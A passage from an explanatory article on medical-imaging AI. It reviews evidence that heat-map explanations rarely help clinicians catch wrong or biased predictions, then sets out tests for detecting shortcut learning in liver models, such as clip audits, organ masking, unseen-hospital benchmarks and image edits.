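|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, prediction and explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and explanation | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the explanations recovered about 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This range is consistent with either a modest benefit or a small harm.

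The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians still followed a biased model when its heat maps exposed the shortcut by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Few of these clinicians specialised in reading images, so radiologists might have done better.

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, gave radiologists right and wrong AI suggestions for mammograms, with no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that across 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. People had designed those explanations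 by hand, so a faulty method of generating heat maps can't explain the result.

The same review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Adding the heat map gave about seven more correct answers out of 875, a difference that was not significant. When the map led a surgeon to change an answer, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

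### Boxes, reports and heat maps compared

The type of explanation also matters. In an experiment that Paul Yi helped run, 220 physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. The advice came with either boxes around the abnormal area or a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, against 85.3% for those who saw the comparison image. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

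Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, yet they rated boxes and example images as about equally useful. They may not have noticed the effect on their own behaviour. In a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal *Radiology*, Yi urged developers to consider how the form of an explanation affects reliance. Radiologists had drawn the boxes, and the experiment compared them only with example images, not with advice that had no explanation.

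In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed 33 physicians and medical students chest X-rays with eight kinds of explanation, including heat maps, boxes, written reports and combinations of these. Participants trusted half of the AI's false diagnoses overall, and made the most false diagnoses themselves when shown heat maps. Yet they did not find heat maps convincing. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated them 2.73 for understandability, below a diagnosis with no explanation (3.24), and thought the heat maps slowed the work down. Confusion is therefore as plausible an explanation for the errors as persuasion by the heat maps. Each kind of explanation came with only one true and one false diagnosis, so the heat maps may also have been paired with a harder X-ray.

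### Do maps help readers catch errors?

*From black-box prediction to transparent insight*, a review of explainable AI for HCC, argues that heat maps let radiologists check a model's focus against their own knowledge. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten specialists rated explanations as useful for confirming or challenging a simulated AI's staging of lung cancer. These ratings don't measure how many errors the specialists caught.

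The most favourable accuracy figures come from *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*. Three radiologists read the study's images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Because the reading with maps always came second, practice and memory could explain some or all of both gains. Kiani and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order.

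For a map to expose errors, it has to look different when the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and the heat lies on the tumour in 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. These last two figures are invented, but a small gap is realistic when both candidate diagnoses concern the same tumour. If the heat is on the tumour, the chance that the model is right is

$$\frac{0.84 \times 0.9}{0.84 \times 0.9 + 0.16 \times 0.8} \approx 0.86$$

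A reassuring heat map should raise a reader's confidence in the model's answer by only two points, so a reader who takes it as confirmation will trust the model too much. When the heat is elsewhere, the model is still right about 72% of the time, so a reader who rejects every such answer will discard far more correct answers than wrong ones.

*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) singles out one case as controversial. The model correctly called a lesion malignant, but seven of eight readers thought its heat map focused on the wrong region. Seven of the eight kept their original, wrong diagnosis of a benign lesion. The map gave them a reason to keep it, though they might have done so without the map.

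The opposite claim, that a plausible map makes a wrong answer more persuasive, also has less support than many people assume. One study of 28 clinicians, reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, is consistent with it. Adding tumour location maps and other detail to a breast cancer model's output lowered diagnostic accuracy compared with the simplest version. But in the much larger trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians misled by a biased model did slightly better with explanations than without. Most of the measured harm comes from the wrong prediction itself, and heat maps have mostly failed to undo it.

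Maps are more reliable at raising trust. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six measured whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong answers, and two found that they do. Both used formats designed to make clinicians stop and compare, such as presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the emergency department study, one of the few in real clinical use, 45 physicians received Grad-CAM maps with predictions for chest X-rays and did not change their diagnoses.

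### Counting over-reliance

Rates of over-reliance depend on who decides that the AI was wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) reports an experiment on knee X-rays in which participants appeared to accept a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of readings. Excluding 23 ambiguous images from the set of 50 lowered the rate to 11.4%. Judging the remaining 27 against independent radiologists, instead of the collection's original labels, lowered it to 7.8%, so doubtful cases and labels accounted for half of the apparent over-reliance. This problem affects the Stanford figures less, because a liver specialist had confirmed each diagnosis using the available special stains, the original report and clinical findings.

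*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that researchers can count changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. At Stanford, the pathologists using the assistant recorded a diagnosis only after seeing its output. They diagnosed the same slide without the assistant in a separate session weeks earlier or later. A pathologist whose two diagnoses differed may have followed the network or may have been unsure about a difficult slide. A liver study could ask for a diagnosis first, then show the prediction, and then add the heat map for a random half of the slides. The difference between the two halves would be the effect of the heat map, provided the study included enough slides on which the network was wrong.

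## Tests that show whether a liver model depends on a shortcut

Heat maps seldom help doctors notice that a model is wrong, so developers need to find any shortcuts before doctors start using the model. They can change the images or choose which patients to compare, then record what happens to the model's scores.

### An audit for surgical clips

Suppose surgical clips appear in 80% of the cancer scans and 10% of the cancer-free scans in a liver CT test set. The AUC compares every cancer scan with every cancer-free scan, and these pairs fall into four kinds, depending on whether each scan shows clips. The table shows how two invented networks do on each kind.

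| Cancer scan | Cancer-free scan | Share of pairs | AUC of clip-only network | AUC of network that uses clip and tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | No clips | 72% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Clips | Clips | 8% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| No clips | No clips | 18% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| No clips | Clips | 2% | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| All | All | 100% | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The clip-only network responds to nothing else in the scan. Its overall AUC is

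$$0.72 \times 1 + (0.08 + 0.18) \times 0.5 + 0.02 \times 0 = 0.85$$

which would look respectable in a paper. But if an auditor computes the AUC separately for patients with clips and patients without, both figures are 0.5, because everyone in a group gets the same score.

The other network also responds to the tumour. In this example, the tumour evidence averages one standard deviation higher in cancer scans, and a clip adds two standard deviations to the score. The network's AUC within each group is 0.76, but when a cancer scan without clips is paired with a cancer-free scan that has them, it ranks the two wrongly about three times out of four. The AUC within a group measures how well the network does when clips can't help it, so the auditor has to examine the mismatched pairs in the fourth row to find out whether clips cause ranking errors.

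Cancer-free patients with clips are scarce. In a set of 100 scans with cancer and 100 without, only ten of the cancer-free scans have clips, and a network that guessed among the scans with clips could score from about 0.31 to 0.69 by chance. An auditor may have to find more of these patients, for instance among people who have had their gallbladder removed.

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023), in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, ran this kind of audit on real data, with the mammogram's source as the possible shortcut instead of the clip. Cancer was present in 0.9% of their American test exams and 31.4% of their British ones. Their network had an AUC of 0.945 on the combined set, but 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British. The combined AUC is higher because the network generally gave British exams higher scores, and about 77% of the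 pairs used to calculate it matched a British exam with cancer to an American exam without.

The team then retrained the network with equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers from each country. The combined AUC fell to 0.920, while the separate figures rose to 0.861 and 0.918. A developer who followed only the combined figure would have rejected the better network. The gap between the pairs that the shortcut helped and the pairs it hurt shrank from 0.367 to 0.092, so retraining reduced the network's reliance on the source but did not eliminate it.

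### Erasing the clip and pasting it in

Changing only the clip in a scan gives stronger evidence that the clip itself raises the score than sorting patients into groups does. People with clips have usually had an operation, and part of the liver may be missing, so a difference in scores between groups may not come from the clip.

In the earlier worked example, the lesion added 0.5 to the score and the clip added 0.75. Erasing the clip lowers the score from 1.25 to 0.5. Pasting the same clip into a scan with no lesion raises the score from 0 to 0.75, so the network gives a healthy liver with a clip a higher score than a liver with cancer and no clip.

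Both edits need a control, because any edit can disturb a network. For the erasure, the auditor can erase a patch of ordinary fat of the same size. For the insertion, the auditor can paste in a harmless object that is just as bright. If erasing the clip lowers the score by 0.75 and erasing the fat lowers it by 0.10, the clip probably accounts for about 0.65 of the drop.

The streaks around a metal clip make it harder to test the network by erasing the clip or pasting one in. If the auditor erases the clip but leaves the streaks, the network may still respond to them, and a clip pasted without streaks may not look like any clip in the training data. Using scans of patients with polymer clips, or simulating the streaks, would help.

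A network may still depend on a surgical clip even if erasing the clip from the image leaves the score unchanged. For example, if the network responds to whichever signal is stronger, the clip or the cut edge of the liver, the cut edge keeps the score up after the clip is erased. Pasting a clip into an image of an intact liver would reveal this dependence, which is a good reason to run both tests.

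*Detecting Spurious Correlations with Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* (Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) describes how Winkler and colleagues tested a skin cancer network on images with and without the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles. The network's predicted probability of cancer was significantly higher when the marks were present.

### Taking away the organ

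Researchers can erase a cue only if they already suspect it. Mahmood and colleagues instead removed the pancreas from abdominal CT scans and checked whether the network could still make the diagnosis. They used scans of 82 people with a normal pancreas and 82 with a pancreatic tumour. The two groups came from different public collections, with the normal scans made on Philips and Siemens scanners and the tumour scans on General Electric ones.

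The team prepared every scan in four ways and trained a separate network on each version.

| What the network received | AUC on test scans prepared in the same way |
|---|---|
| Only the pancreas, with any tumour | 0.82 |
| The whole scan | 0.95 |
| The whole scan without the pancreas | 0.97 |
| An image of the scan's noise | 0.98 |

To make the noise images, they subtracted neighbouring slices from each other, which cancelled out most of the anatomy. They then kept only small, even patches of what remained and averaged them. A person would see only grey speckle in these images, but the network that received them separated the groups almost perfectly. The network that received only the pancreas had the lowest AUC of the four.

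The test set had just 17 scans, so the order of the top three is unreliable, but the results are too far from 0.5 to be luck. Most likely, the networks recognised the scanner. The networks trained on noise or without the pancreas also did significantly worse on 116 further patients, all scanned on one General Electric model. Those scans came from an earlier contrast phase, which may explain some of the drop. Mahmood and colleagues could have predicted problems without these patients, since the sanity tests need only the original data. The same tests would also work for any liver collection in which one hospital supplied most of the cancers.

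A new network trained on noise proves that the data contain a shortcut, but not that the network trained on whole scans uses it. To prove that, researchers have to give the original network scans with the organ removed. Mahmood and colleagues also tested each of their networks on the other three versions.

A sound network can score above 0.5 even after the liver is removed from the image, because cirrhosis also leaves real signs elsewhere in the abdomen. Expecting a score of about 0.5 is therefore too strict a standard for liver models. A high score on noise images is stronger evidence of a shortcut because they contain almost no anatomy, although a patient's size can affect the grain.

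### Hiding the lungs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) hid the relevant organ in a much larger collection of 93,203 chest X-rays labeled for five conditions. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a box over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so the rest of the image contained more information about pneumonia than these three facts.

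The networks trained on complete X-rays did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, for all five conditions. Some of that difference may arise because an X-ray showing only the lungs has a large black area that was absent from the training images. Some of the evidence outside the lungs is also medically relevant, since an enlarged heart is one of the five conditions and fluid around the lungs can lie beyond the edge of the mask.

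The team gave some of the masked X-rays to a radiology resident to find out how much real evidence remained. With the lungs hidden, the resident recognised only 2 of 35 abnormalities, and one of those was an enlarged heart. The networks were therefore probably using something a doctor would not. A liver team could easily copy this step, and without it a high score on masked images is hard to interpret.

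The second part of the study shows how a network can pass the organ-hiding test and still rely on the wrong thing. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose the disease from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc hidden, or 0.44 when a box covered it, and 0.78 with only the disc visible. One would hope for these results from a sound network.

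The team then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one class, and the AUC rose to 1.0. The disc's size is not a sign of glaucoma (doctors compare the disc with the hollow at its centre), so the network was responding to the size of the opening or to the ring of tissue newly visible inside it. For a network trained on complete photographs, the saliency method SHAP had marked the disc as important. The disc is the right place, but the SHAP result doesn't show whether the network used the hollow or only the disc's size.

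### The outline a mask leaves behind

Blacking out an organ removes its texture but leaves its shape. If the removed pixels all get one reserved value, such as pure black, a network can reconstruct the mask from the image, and the mask alone may reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage.

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that blacking out sunglasses or obelisks in photographs lowers accuracy much less than a masking method that hides their shape better, because a black silhouette of an obelisk, for example, is still recognisable.

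The size of a blacked-out liver tumour would be just as visible. In the larger CT collection described earlier, size alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. If a team blacked out every lesion along its edge, a network could still reach that AUC from the size of the blacked-out area, and the team might wrongly conclude that the network relied on something outside the tumour. Blacking out the liver has the same flaw, since cirrhosis changes the shape of the organ.

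A box fitted to the lesion hides its exact outline but still reveals its size. Using one box size for every patient is safer, though it covers some tissue that should have stayed visible. Another check is to give each scan a mask from a patient in the other class. If the predictions match the mask's class, the model is using the mask as its cue. Researchers can also train a network on the masks alone and use its AUC as the baseline for the experiment.

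### Testing at an unseen hospital

Researchers can test a model at a new hospital without masks and without suspecting a particular cue. The most informative liver example is LiFS, the fibrosis benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Nine teams trained their methods on 360 patients and tuned them on 60 more. The organisers then tested the methods on 120 patients from the same centres and 70 from a centre and scanner that were not in the training data. The table gives AUCs for detecting cirrhosis on contrast-enhanced scans.

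| | Same centres | New centre |
|---|---|---|
| Method that did best at the same centres | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Method that did worst at the same centres | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Median of the nine methods | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Radiologist with 8 years' experience | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The methods ranked very differently at the new centre. The best method at the familiar centres came second to last and the worst came second, so a hospital that chose a method by its score at the familiar centres would have chosen badly. These figures are imprecise because only 23 of the 70 new patients did not have cirrhosis. The 95% confidence interval for the method that fell to 0.49 runs from 0.35 to 0.64.

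Part of the drop has nothing to do with the methods. At the familiar centres, 41 of the 57 patients without cirrhosis had only the mildest fibrosis, which is the easiest to tell from cirrhosis. At the new centre it was 5 of 23. Take an invented network with an AUC of 0.85 for cirrhosis against mild fibrosis and 0.65 against the two middle stages. Its overall AUC is

$$0.72 \times 0.85 + 0.28 \times 0.65 \approx 0.79$$

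with the first mix of patients and

$$0.22 \times 0.85 + 0.78 \times 0.65 \approx 0.69$$

with the second. It loses ten points although it works exactly as well as before on each kind of patient.

Liu and colleagues corrected for this by reweighting the familiar patients without cirrhosis so that their mix of stages matched the new centre's. This reduced the median loss across the nine methods and two baseline networks from 19.6 points to 13.7. The individual results still ranged from a gain of 5.3 points to a loss of 33.3, and the researchers could rule out zero change for only three of the 11.

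The remainder combines the effects of the scanner, the magnetic field strength, the scanning protocol and any other differences between the patients. Comparing two scanners with the same field strength at one centre narrows this down a little. The models' AUCs differed between these scanners by a median of 12.2 points, compared with 5.5 and 5.8 for the two radiologists. This suggests that the models were more sensitive to the scanner than the radiologists were, although each scanner was used on different patients.

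The benchmark's other task, separating the mildest stage from the rest, shows how an external test can fail. Only five of the 70 new patients had the mildest stage. Several methods reached an accuracy of 92.86%, the same as a program would get by putting all 70 patients in the more advanced group.

A drop in the model's score at a new hospital is a warning whatever its cause. But the score can hold steady even if the model relies on a shortcut, because both hospitals' images may contain the same cue, as with the chest drains.

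### Editing the disease itself

Generative models can now add a disease to an existing scan, which lets researchers test how a network responds to the disease as well as to the cue. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that takes a real chest X-ray and a short text such as "right upper lobe mass" and returns the same X-ray with the finding added. They took X-rays of people with no abnormality, made six copies of each with a different finding added to each copy, and ran them through four existing networks.

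When signs of one disease were added, all four networks raised their scores for other diseases too. A network that recognised each disease by its own signs would have raised only the score for the added disease. The effect was worst in ElixrB, where adding an unrelated finding raised the predictions for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentiles. The networks seem to have learned partly to detect that a patient is ill and to raise the score for every diagnosis when they do.

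But the editor sometimes changes more than the user requests. Two radiology readers checked 800 edited images and judged 93% of them realistic. They also found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images edited to add fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50% of the images edited to show most of the other findings. A network that raised its score for an enlarged heart may therefore have been right. The generator learned from patients in whom these conditions occur together, so it can reproduce the association that the test is meant to remove. Cooke and colleagues warn that it may also make changes too subtle for a reader to notice.

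They also used the edited images for training, which raised the AUC by 3 to 19% on X-rays from the two collections used to develop the networks and the editor. However, every edited image had one added finding, and the retrained network overcorrected by diagnosing a second disease too rarely when one was already present.

For a liver lesion, simple arithmetic may be safer than a generator. To remove the fading typical of HCC, a researcher can add the difference in median brightness to every pixel of the lesion in the later phases:

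$$x' = x + (m_{\text{liver}} - m_{\text{lesion}})$$

If the liver's median is 100 Hounsfield units and the lesion's is 80, the edit adds 20 to each lesion pixel. The lesion's grain, size and outline stay the same. If a network recognises HCC by its fading, its HCC score should drop, and darkening a benign lesion should raise that lesion's score. If neither score changes, the fading probably contributes little, whatever the heat map looks like. The edit may leave an unnatural edge, so making the same change to a patch of healthy liver is a useful control.

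### Ranking regions over a whole dataset

These tests all work better when researchers know where to make the change. Heat maps can suggest where, but a single map is weak evidence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, which combines the maps from a whole test set into a statistical test. It uses Grad-CAM by default.

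OSCAR compares three networks. One is the network under suspicion. Another predicts the suspected attribute itself, such as the patient's sex. The third is a reference, trained for the same diagnosis as the suspect network but on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are balanced. The steps are as follows:

1. Make a heat map of every test image for each network.
2. Divide the image into regions and rank them by their average heat.
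3. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Measure how far the suspect network's ranking agrees with the attribute network's, after removing whatever the reference network's ranking explains.

The last step uses a partial correlation. With $r_{SA}$ for the correlation between the suspect and attribute rankings, and $r_{SR}$ and $r_{AR}$ for their correlations with the reference, it is

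$$r = \frac{r_{SA} - r_{SR}\, r_{AR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SR}^2)(1 - r_{AR}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{SR}$ is 0.8 and $r_{AR}$ is 0.6. If $r_{SA}$ is 0.48, the partial correlation is zero, because the reference accounts for all the agreement. If $r_{SA}$ is 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.67, so the suspect network shares something with the attribute network that the diagnosis doesn't explain.

Achara and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. They trained the suspect network on data in which nearly all the patients with fluid were women and nearly all those without it were men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions, and it fell towards zero as they balanced the sexes in the training data. On brain MRI for Alzheimer's disease, the partial correlation was 0.89.

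They also measured how well a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from a network's internal features. For one design, the classifier's AUC was 0.924 for the most biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one. A network can therefore contain information about a cue without relying on it, as with the hospital signatures in tissue slides.

OSCAR's p-values are probably too small. It computes them by shuffling the regions at random 10,000 times, as if each region were independent. But in a standard ResNet-50, the Grad-CAM grid has only 49 cells, and the software enlarges it smoothly before dividing it into more regions than that, so neighbouring regions have similar values by construction. Any fault in the maps also affects OSCAR's results. The method also needs images that line up from patient to patient. Livers vary in shape and position, so researchers would first have to align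 the scans to a common template.

As a further check, the researchers reduced the influence of the regions OSCAR had identified. On photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 21% to 75% with one network. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30% with one network and fell slightly with the other. The sex-related cues in the X-rays seemed to be spread across the image, which left few regions to suppress.

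In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) look inside the network for the layers where a shortcut appears. This could help detect diffuse cues, but someone would still have to work out what the cue is.

### Predicting the radiologist's features first

Some developers build the model around features that radiologists already use, so that its predictions do not need to be explained afterwards. dLI-RADS, the classifier for small lesions by Sarfati and colleagues, computes eight numbers for each lesion and combines them in a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

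Three of the numbers measure LI-RADS features directly. They compare the lesion's median brightness with the liver's in the arterial phase (early brightening), with the liver's in the venous phase (fading), and with the brightness of the lesion's own rim (a bright capsule). The fourth is the lesion's size. Neural networks supply the other four. Three estimate the probability that each of the same features is present, and the last estimates the probability of HCC directly.

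On 171 lesions from a Korean hospital, dLI-RADS identified 93% of the HCCs, compared with 78% for radiologists who applied the strictest LI-RADS category. It correctly ruled out 74% of the other lesions. Nobody had recorded the LI-RADS features of these other lesions, so it is unclear whether the radiologists would have mistaken fewer of them for HCC. On 84 lesions from the European centres that supplied the training data, dLI-RADS was 80% accurate and the radiologists were 74% accurate, which was enough to show that the method was not materially worse than the radiologists.

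A radiologist can look at the scan and disagree with a statement such as "fading: 90% likely", which a heat map does not allow. But one of the eight numbers comes from an ordinary black box, a network that predicts HCC directly. On the European lesions, that network alone reached an AUC of 0.706, and all eight numbers together reached 0.756. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that including this network makes the method only partly interpretable.

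A network could also predict the named features from a shortcut. The fading network learned from radiologists' labels and received the lesion's outline along with the images. If radiologists recorded fading more often in large lesions, the network could learn to predict fading from the outline's size. If one centre recorded fading more often than the others, the network could learn to predict it from the grain of that centre's scanner. The brightness edit described above would test whether the network learned to detect fading itself.

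The direct measurements are much harder to corrupt. A difference between two medians hardly depends on grain or lesion size, but it does depend on contrast timing, because the same tumour stands out less if the hospital scans a few seconds too early or too late.

Size is the most worrying cue. In the Korean set, the HCCs averaged 26.0 mm, while 39 of the 65 other lesions were cysts or fatty lumps that averaged 9.7 mm. By the same rough formula as before, size alone would give an AUC of about 0.84 on that set, the same as dLI-RADS. For the European lesions, the estimate is 0.72, against 0.76 for dLI-RADS. The Korean result therefore can't show that the other seven numbers helped, though equal AUCs don't prove that the model relied on size. The researchers could settle this with the data they already have by comparing lesions of similar size.

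### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests should come first, and the data from an unseen hospital last. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration discourages repeated use of test data. A team that keeps adjusting its model to one outside hospital ends up fitting the model to that hospital too. A liver team could proceed like this:

1. **Before training, count the cues.** Tabulate the diagnosis against hospital, scanner, contrast timing, lesion size, sex and objects such as clips and stents. Train simple models on these facts alone, and a network on noise images. High scores show which shortcuts are available.
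2. **Draw heat maps of a random sample.** Use Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on at least 60 patients, include the model's errors, and print the probability beside each map. List every place that is hot in several patients and has no medical explanation.
3. **Compare the right patients.** For each cue on either list, compute the AUC within groups and on the mismatched pairs, with confidence intervals. Collect more patients where a group is too small.
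4. **Change the images.** Erase and paste the local cues, alter the grain or brightness for the diffuse ones, and edit the sign of disease that the model is supposed to use. Decide beforehand how large a change in the score would count as dependence, and run the control edits.
5. **Repair and repeat.** Balance the data or remove the cue, retrain, and go back to the second step, because the network may have moved on to the next easiest cue.
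6. **Test once at an unseen hospital.** Choose one with different scanners and, if possible, different habits of treatment. Correct for its mix of patients and have radiologists read the same scans.

Grad-CAM belongs in the second step because its maps can point to a cue that nobody had thought of. It can't be used to rule out a cue on the list, since a model may rely on stain, grain or timing without the map showing it.
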